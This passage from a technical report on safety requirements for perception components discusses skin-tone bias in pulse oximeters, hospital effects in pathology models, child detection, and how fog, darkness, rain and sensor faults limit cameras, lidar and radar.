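| Difference in average error over 100° of ITA | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |

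The manufacturer must show each result with statistical significance, so the whole 95% confidence interval must lie within the limit, which makes the limits stricter than they look. Martin and colleagues still argue that 1.5 points may be too lenient, because differences of about that size were associated with large differences in how often low oxygen was missed in their own patients.

A limit on missed cases would address the harm more directly, but it would be hard to set from this laboratory study. The share of missed cases depends heavily on how many patients are close to the cut-off, and the study deliberately spreads readings over the whole range, whereas patients cluster in part of it. A manufacturer could estimate the share by combining the measured errors with the saturations seen in real patients.

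FDA's pulse-oximeter guidance is still a draft, and its recommendations would not bind manufacturers even in final form. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalising it among FDA's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027. The draft excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of those in pharmacies and online shops, according to MedTech Dive. Past experience with voluntary recommendations is discouraging. FDA recommended testing on diverse skin tones in 2013, but an analysis reported by Sleep Review found that only 25% of FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

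### Hospitals and scanners

Differences between sites can cause a learned model to make errors even when the patients are alike. In pathology, laboratory staff cut tissue into thin slices, then stain and scan them. Each step varies between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows images of the same classes of tissue from several centres, and those from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another.

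Stain color becomes a problem when it predicts whether a slide contains cancer. Suppose that two hospitals stain their slides differently, and that 90% of the training slides from hospital A contain cancer while 90% of those from hospital B do not. A model that used only the stain to label A's slides "cancer" and B's "no cancer" would be right 90% of the time. At a third hospital, where half the slides contain cancer and all have the same stain, it would be right only half the time. Testing the model on more slides from A and B would not reveal this.

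*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models, large networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, which developers use to build smaller classifiers. In all ten, the numbers strongly encoded which hospital the image came from. When a classifier mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the other type from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, in the same evaluation, the hospital could be predicted from the numbers with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the models.

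A later evaluation of 20 models, also summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, scored how strongly each model's numerical output reflects biology relative to the hospital. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 would be full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' output for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the drops in performance, even when combined.

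Further training against the specific differences seems to help more. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised the average robustness score of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the scores converged at around 0.9. The models became slightly worse at grouping images by tissue class on one dataset. The robustness scores describe a model's internal numbers, so they can't serve as a safety requirement by themselves. A hospital needs to know how many cancers the finished classifier misses on the hospital's own slides, so the requirement should limit that number for each site.

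Comparing hospitals also mixes several dimensions, because the patients, the stain and the scanner all change together. Scanning the same slides on two machines isolates the scanner's effect. Engineers need to know this effect when a hospital replaces its scanner, because a requirement that specifies only the hospital would appear to cover the new scanner even though nobody had tested it.

### Children and adults on the road

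Children appear smaller than adults at the same distance from a camera, because an object's height in the image is proportional to its real height and inversely proportional to its distance. If an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 51 pixels tall at 40 metres, a child 1.1 metres tall appears 33 pixels tall at that distance, about the same as the adult at 62 metres. A detector that works well for adults up to 50 metres away may therefore start to miss children at much shorter distances, where the car has less time to brake.

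The number of pixels a child covers probably doesn't fully explain why detectors miss children. In the simulated braking experiments in *From Failure to Alignment*, retraining on images of children stopped the collisions in normal weather with the same camera, so the original images must have contained enough information. Engineers should therefore check both the resolution and the number of children in the training data. The requirement should give a range of body heights and the distance at which the detector must find people of each height.

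### Measuring the cause or a proxy

Body height is a cause of the detection problem, and age is a proxy for height. An engineer who writes "children" into a requirement leaves out short adults and people in wheelchairs, although they may be equally hard to detect. Age may also matter for other reasons, such as a child's tendency to run into the road, which would justify a stricter threshold. Height therefore belongs among the requirement's conditions, while behaviour should inform the choice of threshold.

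The same question arises with pigment and ethnicity. Melanin distorts the light, but a study could recruit many people from ethnic minorities and still include few with very dark skin. In the study of 579 patients, skin colour varied widely within each self-identified race. FDA's draft accordingly bases its accuracy criteria on skin tone and states that the Monk scale is not a proxy for racial and ethnic diversity.

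Clinics don't routinely measure skin pigment, as *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out, so researchers working from old records have often had to use race and ethnicity as a proxy for it. Their results were still useful as warnings. One study in the review *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* estimated that 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen that the oximeter missed.

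A proxy can also reveal a difference whose cause nobody has identified. HealthDay's *Pulse Oximetry-Based Scoring May Miss Sleep Apnea Events in Black Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of two sleep studies. When people's breathing was interrupted, the oximeter registered the required 4% drop in oxygen about 20% less often in Black participants than in white ones. Pigment may explain this, but a comparison by self-identified race can't rule out other causes. Manufacturers should base tests before sale on the cause where they can measure it, and hospitals should keep comparing results by ethnicity afterwards.

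### How finely to divide

Broad groups can hide the same failures that an overall average hides. FDA gives the exact colour of each step on the Monk chart, so the corresponding ITA can be calculated. It is about 50° for step 5 and about −20° for step 7, so the middle group runs from light skin to brown in the categories that Martin and colleagues used. People match skin to a chart by eye, so the real boundaries will be less exact, but an average over this group could still hide a large difference within it.

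FDA's third criterion partly solves this by treating ITA as a continuous quantity, so nobody has to draw boundaries between groups and every participant contributes to the estimate. However, it requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship between ITA and error. Martin and colleagues found that error generally increased as skin got darker, but not in a straight line, so a single figure for the change in error over 100° of ITA could understate a sharp rise at the dark end.

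Narrow groups can also produce false alarms. If a program finds 90% of cases in every group, and analysts test ten groups with 20 cases each, there is about a 36% chance that at least one group will score 75% or less. A worst-group measure reports the lowest score, even when it is due to bad luck. Analysts can reduce the problem by choosing the groups before they see the results and reporting a confidence interval for each.

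Combining factors makes groups even smaller. Under FDA's quotas, a study of 150 people could include as few as 38 in the darkest group, of whom only 16 need be women. Dividing them by age as well would leave only a handful in each combination. Nobody can recruit enough people for every combination, so it makes sense to begin with those in which one factor is likely to worsen the effect of another. For oximeters, dark skin with poor circulation is an obvious candidate. FDA asks manufacturers to report the strength of participants' pulse signals, but its draft sets no quota for people who have both dark skin and a weak signal, and few of the healthy volunteers it calls for are likely to have both.

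### Equal performance or a minimum for every group?

A requirement for equal performance limits the gap between groups, whereas a minimum sets a threshold that every group must reach. The argument for a minimum is that an error harms the patient regardless of how well the component performs on other people. A developer can also close a gap by making the component worse. Under a rule that allows a gap of 5 percentage points, a program that finds 98% of cases in one group and 90% in another fails, while one that finds 88% and 85% passes, although it misses more cases in both groups.

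The five English oximeters provide a real example. The model that missed the fewest cases in lighter skin, 1.2%, missed about 8% in darker skin, between six and seven times as many. The worst model missed 26.9% and 62.2%, a ratio of only 2.3. A rule that limited the ratio would favour the worst model, although a patient with dark skin would be far safer with the other. (Oximeters that miss few cases tend to raise more false alarms, so the requirement would need a limit on those too.)

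One argument for requiring equality is that doctors and patients apply the same cut-off to everyone, so a consistent difference between groups can do harm even when the device is accurate enough in each. In the bell-curve calculation above, both oximeters would satisfy a minimum accuracy of Arms below 3 in every group, yet one missed over three times as many cases as the other. A limit on the difference in average error would rule this out. A minimum also gives developers no reason to improve results for the worst-served group once they have reached it. Regulators may reasonably object to that when a remedy is available.

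FDA's draft limits the difference in average error between groups but sets no minimum accuracy for each group. Suppose that the three Monk groups contribute equal numbers of readings and have no average error, and that Arms is 2% in the two lighter groups and 3.5% in the darkest. The overall Arms is then about 2.6%. With enough participants, the device would pass all three criteria, even though its readings for the darkest group were too scattered to meet the 3% limit.

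For safety, it is better to require every group to meet a minimum standard on the error that causes the harm, such as missed low oxygen, missed cancers or missed pedestrians, than to limit only the gap between groups. A limit on the gap is a useful addition where everyone faces the same cut-off and developers can correct the difference. It makes less sense for pedestrians at long range, where a child will always occupy fewer pixels than an adult. The image limits how reliably a system can detect children at that range, so a developer could achieve equality only by detecting adults less reliably than the camera permits.

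## How do weather and light limit what a sensor can deliver?

A distant child occupies few pixels even on a clear day, and fog or darkness can remove the little detail those pixels hold. No amount of training can recover that detail. In other bad-weather images, a child or a stop sign is still quite visible, but a detector can miss it because it was trained on few such images. More foggy training images may help that detector, whereas lost detail requires another sensor, better lighting or a slower car. Engineers therefore need to know how much detail each condition removes before the image reaches the model.

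### How fog removes contrast

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. The droplets deflect some of the light travelling from a stop sign to a camera. They also scatter daylight from the surroundings into the camera, which adds a grey haze to the image. Both effects grow with distance and bring the sign's brightness closer to that of the fog behind it.

Suppose that the sign has brightness L₀ and the foggy horizon behind it has brightness L_h. The extinction coefficient β measures how quickly the fog removes light per metre of path. At distance d, the camera receives

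L(d) = L₀ exp(−βd) + L_h (1 − exp(−βd)).

Contrast is the difference between the sign and the horizon, divided by the brightness of the horizon. Putting L(d) into that definition gives

C(d) = C₀ exp(−βd),

where C₀ is the sign's contrast close up. Visibility, V, is the distance at which a black object against the horizon fades to the lowest contrast an observer can detect. If that threshold is 2%, then exp(−βV) = 0.02, so V = 3.912/β. The share of contrast left at distance d is therefore 0.02^(d/V), which depends only on how far away the sign is compared with the visibility.

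SR1 requires the stop-sign detector to work at up to 80 metres. The table shows how much of the sign's contrast remains at that distance, using thresholds of 2% and 5% to define visibility.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 80 m (2% threshold) | Contrast left at 80 m (5% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 46% | 55% |
| 200 m | 21% | 30% |
| 100 m | 4% | 9% |

Meteorologists use both thresholds. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from the international body for lighthouses and buoys, gives 5% as the agreed value for practical observation and 2% as the value under ideal conditions. Weather station instruments use the 5% threshold. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, they measure the distance through air over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. This distance is usually close, but not identical, to the visibility of a distant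 object.

The choice of threshold changes how strict a test is. Fog with a visibility of 200 metres in a weather station's report would have a visibility of 261 metres under the 2% definition. A requirement should therefore state the threshold along with the distance, or give β instead.

### Why "high fog" is not a test condition

The stop-sign table in MLR2 lists fog as none, low, medium or high. One test team could reasonably take "high" to mean a visibility of 400 metres, and another 100 metres. At 80 metres, the first team's camera would receive about ten times as much contrast as the second's, so the same detector might pass one test and fail the other. Specifying "a visibility of 200 metres at the 2% threshold" would fix the contrast at that distance and let both teams check their fog with an instrument.

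Words for rain are just as unreliable. Two experiments described below call 16 mm/h and 10 to 20 mm/h "light" rain, while BSI's taxonomy puts all of these rates in its heavy band. Even a rate averaged over a stated time and area, as BSI requires, does not fully describe the test conditions. *Proof of Concept Study* (Jones, Dudley and colleagues, 2020), a report for the UK government, traces several ways rain affects sensor data: drops in the air, spray from the road, and films of water on the sensor and on the target object. Two tests at the same rate can differ in all of these.

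Natural weather is also difficult to measure. Engineers in a UK project kept 17 sensors on a 200-metre outdoor range near Pitlochry in Scotland from November 2024 to March 2025, as Claytex's *Sim4CAMSens* describes. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* (2026) lists measuring the weather among the project's biggest challenges, because conditions vary widely over short distances and times. Judging fog from the images of the camera being tested can also be misleading. In *Feasibility study of fog detection and visibility*, the Dutch weather service KNMI estimated visibility from contrast in camera images and greatly overestimated it on a foggy day, because too few suitable dark objects could still be seen.

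The contrast law assumes uniform fog, daylight and a background of open horizon. At night, a car's headlights light up the droplets in front of it, so the fog's brightness depends on the headlights as well as on β. A fog requirement therefore needs a separate test in darkness.

### What the camera recorded in an indoor test

In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) compared sensors in controlled weather, using an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, with a rain system and a fog generator. They drove a white compact SUV towards a stationary camera, lidar and radar from 20 metres away, at 15 to 20 km/h. They repeated this in dry air, in rain at 16 and 98 mm/h, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres, both in daylight and in complete darkness.

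In daylight, fog degraded the camera's performance most. An object detector trained on real traffic images gave the car a much lower confidence score in fog than in dry air, and the score recovered only when the car was close. The contrast law predicts this, because fog with a visibility of 8 metres leaves only 2% of the contrast at 8 metres. Few people would drive in such fog, so the result shows the direction of the effect better than its size on a road.

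Whole-image contrast was highest in the daylight fog. The fog had spread the brightness values in the hall over a wider range, even though the car was harder to see. A test based on whole-image contrast would have rated these images best, so engineers need to measure the contrast between the object and its immediate background.

### Glare and darkness

A camera pixel collects light up to a maximum, and everything brighter gets the same value. Electronic noise hides small differences between dark areas. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels it can record in one exposure. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and its noise is about 5 electrons, its dynamic range is about 2,000 to 1. With a low sun behind a stop sign, the sky near the sun may be far more than 2,000 times as bright as the sign's shaded face. An exposure short enough to preserve the sky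 would hide the sign in noise, and one long enough for the sign would turn the sky plain white. Cameras can combine several exposures to widen the range, but when the car is moving, the scene changes slightly between them.

Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and spreads a veil of light over the image. If the veil adds twice as much light as the background had, contrast falls to a third of its original value. Unlike the effect of fog, the veil depends mainly on the sun's angle and strength rather than on the distance to the sign. The glare angles in MLR2 are therefore more useful than its fog levels, but the requirement should also specify brightness, because haze can dim the sun without changing its angle.

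Darkness reduces information by increasing noise relative to the signal. Light arrives in separate photons, and if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day has a random error of about 1%, which rises to about 10% if it collects only 100 at night. When visibility is 200 metres, an object that started at full contrast has 21% contrast left at 80 metres. That is about 21 times the noise in a single pixel by day, but only about twice the noise at night. Longer exposures collect more light but add motion blur, since a car travelling at 30 miles per hour moves 27 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second.

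In the Ingolstadt hall, the blurriest images came from the dark runs, possibly because the camera had lengthened its exposure automatically. The detector often missed the car altogether, even though nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a production camera and radar on a track under some of the new conditions in Europe's consumer safety ratings (*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*). At night, the camera detected its targets much less often and located them less accurately, while the radar's performance hardly changed. Because the camera came with its own recognition software, the results don't show how much of the loss happened in the optics.

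### Lidar loses light in both directions

A lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and measures how long each takes to return from an object. Each return gives one point, and together the points form a three-dimensional picture. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so the share of light that survives is exp(−2βd). At 80 metres in 200-metre visibility, where a camera retains 21% of the contrast, a lidar would retain only about 4% of the light it would have received in clear air. (This assumes that the fog affects infrared light about as much as visible light, which is roughly true.)

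*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) tested four lidars in a fog chamber and found major problems. Engineers can't simply turn up the power to compensate because, as the paper notes, these sensors usually operate close to the eye-safety limit already. Choosing a wavelength also involves a trade-off. Water absorbs much more light at 1,550 nanometres than at 905, the wavelength of many car lidars, but eye-safety rules allow stronger pulses at 1,550 because water in the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina.

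Droplets also reflect some of the pulse straight back. This backscatter creates points where no object exists. Sezgin and colleagues found that fog produced a ring of false points around their lidar. The number of points on the ground in front of it fell from about 14,000 in dry air to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Yet the average strength of all the returns was highest in fog, because the false points close to the sensor were so bright. The average over the whole scene was therefore misleading, as it was for the camera's contrast. Dust can also produce false points and hide real objects. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reviews earlier tests in which lidars picked up airborne dust and the cloud hid the obstacles behind it.

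A lidar's range also depends on the object's surface. For *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, Kim, Park and Kim (2023) drove a car with a 905-nanometre lidar past square panels with 60-centimetre sides on a test road in South Korea. They tested five materials at five distances from 10 to 50 metres, in rain at four rates from 10 to 40 mm/h and in fog with visibilities of 50, 100 and 150 metres, making five drives for each combination.

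A panel covered in retroreflective film, which sends light back towards its source, returned at least 74% as many points in every condition as it did in clear weather. A bare steel panel returned no points at 20 metres or beyond when fog reduced visibility to 50 metres. By the formula above, a lidar 20 metres from its target in such fog would receive between 4% and 9% of the light it would receive in clear air, depending on the threshold used to define visibility. A black panel returned no points even at 10 metres once rain reached 20 mm/h.

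A lidar test on road signs, which usually have retroreflective faces, is a poor guide to how well lidar detects a pedestrian in dark clothes. Engineers should treat the target's material as a separate dimension and test it together with the weather. Kim and colleagues found that worse weather did not always reduce the number of lidar points. Light rain increased the number of points on a transparent plastic panel, probably because water drops on its surface reflected the laser. They also had difficulty keeping rain and fog uniform along the road, so some of the irregular results may be due to the weather rather than the material. Testing only the most severe level of a dimension is risky if a sensor can perform worse at an intermediate level.

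### Radar and the same rain

Car radars commonly work at about 77 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are far smaller than that and barely disturb the waves. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so they absorb and scatter some of the energy (attenuation) and reflect some of it back as false detections (clutter). In the Ingolstadt hall, the radar detected rain out to about 5 metres at 16 mm/h and about 11 metres at 98 mm/h. It still returned many points from the car in every condition, with the fewest in heavy rain. A film of water on the radar's cover may have contributed to that reduction.

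In *A Method for the Characterization of Perception Sensors*, Stowe, Beale and colleagues compared all three sensor types in the same simulated rain on a test track in the United States. They mounted the sensors on one car and varied the distance to a second car, first on a dry road and then between towers that sprayed water. The last column below compares the ranges measured in dry and wet conditions.

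| Sensor | Maximum range, dry | Maximum range, rain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with object detection | 133.3 m | 116.3 m | −13% |
| 32-beam lidar | 37.5 m | 29.2 m | −22% |
| Solid-state lidar | 145.0 m | 113.7 m | −22% |
| 77 GHz radar, short range | 66.4 m | 66.2 m | 0% |
| 77 GHz radar, long range, wide beam | 102.2 m | 100.5 m | −2% |
| 77 GHz radar, long range, narrow beam | 203.2 m | 203.2 m | 0% |
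| 24 GHz radar, short range | 98.0 m | 24.8 m | −75% |

The paper also states that rain reduced the range of all nine sensors by at least 10%, which does not match these figures for the 77 GHz radars. The solid-state lidar's range on the dry track fell short of the 600 metres on its data sheet by much more than the further loss in rain, so engineers shouldn't base a range requirement on the data sheet.

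Rain normally attenuates waves at 24 GHz less than at 77 GHz, so attenuation alone would predict a smaller loss than the 24 GHz radar showed. This radar reports finished objects, whereas the others report individual points, and Stowe and colleagues suspect that its tracking software was more easily disrupted. If so, the radar waves probably still reached the car and came back, but the software discarded or lost the signal.

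Radar resists weather and can provide a backup for detecting the car ahead, but it can't read a stop sign or see its colour. For the sign, an engineer would have to rely on the camera, a map of known signs, or perhaps a lidar that recognises the shape of the panel.

### Combined conditions in the NIST simulation

Weather and light often deteriorate together. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested such combinations on their simulated stop sign. Their first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, precipitation, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, including none, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather and more ways of hiding or altering the sign.

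Vassilev and colleagues ran five detectors on the same images and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. They counted a scenario as safe if the average reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign and stayed at or above that level. This is the stopping distance at 30 miles per hour on a dry road. They also treated a large standard deviation among the five confidences as a warning sign. Fog density and the height of the sun had the greatest effect of the five weather settings. The detectors disagreed most in thick fog with the sun below the horizon.

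The study describes eight of its simulated scenarios in detail, including these six:

| Sign | Weather and light | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by a parked ambulance | clear day | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Partly hidden by the ambulance | night, 67% precipitation | about 0 | about 12.55 m |
| Partly hidden by the ambulance | day, 33% cloud, 67% precipitation | about 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
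| Partly hidden by the ambulance | night, 67% cloud, 33% precipitation, 33% fog | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Altered colour, contrast and texture | clear day | about 0.40 | about 8 m, after large swings |
| Altered colour, contrast and texture | low sun, 71% fog | about 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In the first four rows, the ambulance caused most of the delay in detection. The detectors were already 12 metres too late on a clear day, and the worst weather added only about 2 metres. The altered sign gives better evidence that fog and low light make another problem worse, since they reduced confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. All eight scenarios involve an obstructed or altered sign, so none isolates the effect of weather. To measure how two conditions interact, engineers need to compare results with neither condition, each one alone, and both together.

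The criterion was also too lenient for rain. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres throughout, although their own formula gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt. A detector that became confident at 30 metres in the rain would have passed, but the car could not have stopped in time.

The simulator's settings are hard to translate into requirements. The study gives a fog density of 67% on the simulator's scale but doesn't state the visibility. One scenario presented as severe glare puts the sun at −10 degrees, which is below the horizon and which the study elsewhere treats as night. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. Their two road tests had a person standing in front of the sign, so the tests support the findings on obstruction more than those on weather. The study is useful for deciding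 which combinations to test first, but its distances shouldn't go into an ODD.

### Telling a sensor limit from a model weakness

Engineers can't identify the cause of a missed detection in bad weather or poor light from the test result alone. In American Automobile Association tests described in *Performance Testing for Sensors in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Connected Places Catapult and NPL, 2020), none of the cars detected an adult pedestrian dummy at night. The cameras may have recorded too little light, or the software may have missed a figure that was in the image. Engineers need the sensor's raw data to tell which happened, and Connected Places Catapult and NPL recommend that manufacturers provide access to it.

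Engineers can use the raw data to measure what the sensor received from an object before any detector processes it. Stowe and colleagues used satellite positioning to locate a target car, drew a box around that position in the lidar data and counted the points inside. If the box is empty, the lidar has delivered nothing a model could learn from. A box with a few points is harder to interpret, because a real detector would have to find them without knowing where to look.

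The 2% threshold applies to human eyes, so a camera needs its own limit, which depends on how the object's contrast compares with the camera's noise and on how large the object appears. Suppose a stop sign covers 200 pixels and differs from its background by 100 brightness levels in clear air, and each pixel has random noise of 3 levels. Averaging over all 200 pixels reduces the noise to 3/√200, or about 0.2 levels. At 80 metres in 100-metre visibility, the sign still differs from the background by about 4.4 levels, roughly 20 times the remaining noise. The image clearly shows that something is there, although the lettering, which covers far fewer pixels, may be unreadable. In 50-metre visibility, the difference falls to about 0.2 levels, roughly equal to the noise, and no detector could reliably find the sign in that frame.

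Engineers can also run other detectors on the same images. If one of them finds the sign and locates it correctly, the image contained enough information, and the detector that missed it has a weakness. The wide disagreement in many of the NIST scenarios therefore suggests weaknesses in at least some of the models. When all five miss the sign, the image may lack the information, or the models may share a weakness because they were all trained on the same photographs. Because models can fail together in this way, a small standard deviation doesn't prove safety.

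A third test is to retrain the model. If retraining fixes the misses, as it did for children in simulated fog in *From Failure to Alignment*, the images already contained enough information. If detection doesn't improve, that is weaker evidence that the information was missing, because the new training images may have been too few or of the wrong kind.

In the night runs in Ingolstadt, the detector missed the car even though half of its training images came from night scenes. This does not establish that the camera was the cause, because the lighting may have differed from that in the training images. In the hall, only the car's own lights were on and nothing illuminated the car itself, whereas night images from real traffic often include headlights and street lamps. Engineers could repeat the run with the same detector and headlights beside the camera. If the detector then found the car,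 better lighting would be a remedy, though retraining on cars without outside lighting might also work.

When the sensor is the limit, the requirement has to change how the car drives. In 100-metre visibility, only 4% of the stop sign's contrast is left at 80 metres. A car going 30 miles per hour on a wet road can stop in 51 metres, and at that distance 14% of the contrast remains. Slowing down makes detection easier because the car can get closer to the sign before having to recognise it.

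## How do known sensor failures become test conditions?

Fog and darkness degrade the data even from a working sensor. Sensors also leave the factory slightly misaligned, wear out, get dirty and pick up interference from nearby electronics. To turn one of these problems into a test condition, engineers need to know what it does to the data, how severe it can get and how long it lasts.

### The parameter diagram

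A parameter diagram, or P-diagram, is a reliability engineering tool that separates a device's intended behaviour from everything that can disturb it. Engineers call the disturbances noise factors and sort them into five groups. Researchers at the University of Warwick began with lidar, listing 16 factors in *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella, 2020). They then identified 30 for cameras in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022). *A noise analysis of 4D RADAR* (Chan, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues) considered 22 for 4D radar, which measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and speed.

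| Group | Lidar examples | Camera examples |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | differences between laser diodes | misaligned lens |
| Change over time | worn scanning parts | ageing electronics |
| Usage | damaged lens | scratches, dirt |
| Environment | rain, mud | saturation, extreme temperature |
| System interaction | interference from other lidars | windscreen distortion, unstable power supply |

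For each factor, engineers then mark which of the sensor's outputs it changes. A camera's outputs are frame rate, pixel intensity, pixel position and dropped frames. For lidar, the Warwick team used the strength of each return, the pulse's travel time, the direction of the beam and the coordinates of the resulting point. Testers use this to decide what to alter. For example, an ageing laser weakens the returns, so the faintest points disappear. A worn scanner sends pulses in slightly wrong directions, so the points move.

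### A misaligned lens

A lens can be mounted slightly crooked at assembly, or a knock can turn the whole camera. Both make objects appear at the wrong pixel position. If the camera points one degree too far to the side, a stop sign 80 metres away appears 1.4 metres from its true position, which exceeds SR3's limit of 1.2 metres. At that distance, an error of 0.86 degrees is enough to reach the limit.

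Distance estimates can be even more sensitive. Some software calculates how far away an object is from the angle below the horizon at which it meets the road. For a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, a pedestrian's feet at 40 metres are about 2 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts by half a degree, the estimate becomes 32 or 53 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

An ordinary image test would miss this fault because people draw the true boxes on the same shifted images that the detector receives. The boxes still match, and mean average precision barely changes, so a detector could meet MLR1 while the car violated SR3. Engineers need to compare the reported position with an independent measurement, as Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) did in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US Department of Transportation.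 They drove past a parked car twice, once with a calibrated camera and once with a miscalibrated one, and used satellite positioning as the reference. The miscalibrated camera placed the car a few metres from its true position, with the largest errors at long range.

Shahbeigi and colleagues classify sensor alignment as either normal or misaligned. A tester needs specific misalignment angles, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1 degree, because a detector might work at the smallest angle and fail at the largest.

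### A scratched or dirty lens

Gravel thrown up by other cars can scratch a lens or the windscreen in front of it. Scratches scatter light across the image and lower its contrast, which changes pixel intensity. Dirt blocks light. Clear deposits such as tree sap bend it, which changes pixel position as well as intensity. Dirt close to the lens is far out of focus. A speck 2 millimetres wide in front of a 4-millimetre opening blocks at most a quarter of the light from any direction, so it looks like a faint smudge rather than a black spot.

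Stowe and colleagues imitated this damage by placing acrylic sheets in front of the sensors. They sandblasted some sheets with 1, 5 or 10 passes to represent pitting, applied silicone sealant to others to represent sap, and painted others with 3, 6 or 12 coats of shellac. When they tested lane detection on one production car, 12 coats caused fewer errors than 3 or 6. They suggest that the thickest sample had fewer air bubbles and so distorted the light less.

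The number of coats was therefore a poor measure of severity. Engineers could instead measure how much light or contrast a sample removes. *Rad-R* (2026), a dataset of recordings from deliberately impaired car radars, took this approach. It used plastic sheets over a radar to produce 30% and 60% blockage, and calibrated each sheet by how much it weakened the echo from a standard reflector.

### An unstable power supply

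Other equipment in a car can put electrical noise on the camera's supply line. A camera sensor commonly reads its image row by row, so a ripple in the voltage can appear as horizontal stripes. At 30 frames a second and 1,080 rows per frame, the sensor reads about 32,400 rows a second, so a 1,000-hertz ripple would repeat about every 32 rows. A distant sign 30 rows tall would cover roughly one bright stripe and one dark one. The stripes do the most harm at night, when the signal from the scene is weakest.

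*Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (2020) argues that the main noise often comes from outside the image sensor, so improving the chip may make little difference in a car. It proposes injecting electrical noise to find the frequencies that affect each sensor model most. A related project, *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020), focuses on the power supply lines. Engineers could add a ripple of known voltage to a supply line and vary its frequency while the camera films a dark scene, then run the detector on the images from the frequencies that cause the most noise. The remedy may be a better filter on the supply line, which would be cheaper than retraining the detector.

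A deeper dip in voltage can restart the camera, which loses frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave out factors that affect only frame rate or dropped frames, because these don't change the content of the images the detector receives. That is reasonable for a requirement on the detector, but the car still needs a requirement that limits dropped frames. SR1 requires correct detection in 95% of frames, and a camera that drops every other frame could still satisfy it. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour takes about 2.2 seconds to go from 80 metres to 51 metres from the sign, the last point at which it can stop on a wet road. At 30 frames a second the detector gets 65 frames in that time, and the failing camera would deliver only half of them.

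### Failures that the lists can miss

A P-diagram starts from the sensor, so it can overlook failures that arise from the way a healthy sensor works. Many LED signs flash too fast for people to notice. Suppose a speed-limit sign is lit for 2 milliseconds out of every 10, and a camera exposes each frame for 1 millisecond in bright daylight. The exposure overlaps the lit period 30% of the time, so the sign is dark in most frames. If the camera takes exactly 30 frames a second, the sign will be visible in at most one frame out of three, and possibly in none, depending on the timing. An exposure longer than 8 milliseconds would always catch some of the sign's light, but it might turn the rest of a sunny scene white.

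*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists 26 camera failures by component, from dead pixels to a missing colour filter. The list doesn't include flicker from illuminated signs, because flicker occurs without any component failing. To test for it, a tester has to set the sign's flash rate, the share of time it is lit, and the camera's exposure, then film the sign for many frames.

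Mirror-like surfaces cause similar trouble for lidar. A pulse that hits a pane of glass at an angle may bounce away and never return, which leaves a hole in the data. It may also bounce onto a pedestrian and come back by the same route. If the glass is 15 metres away and the pedestrian is 10 metres from the glass, the lidar places a point 25 metres away, behind the pane. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes a related problem in which a film of water on the road absorbs the pulse, so the ground disappears from the data.

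Radar produces ghost targets when its waves bounce off a wall or crash barrier. Suppose a car is 40 metres straight ahead and a barrier runs parallel to the road 5 metres to the side. Waves that travel to the car and back via the barrier make a second car appear about 41 metres away, 10 metres to the side and beyond the barrier. Software can discard this ghost if it has the barrier's position. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such reflections can also make real returns vanish or become unstable.

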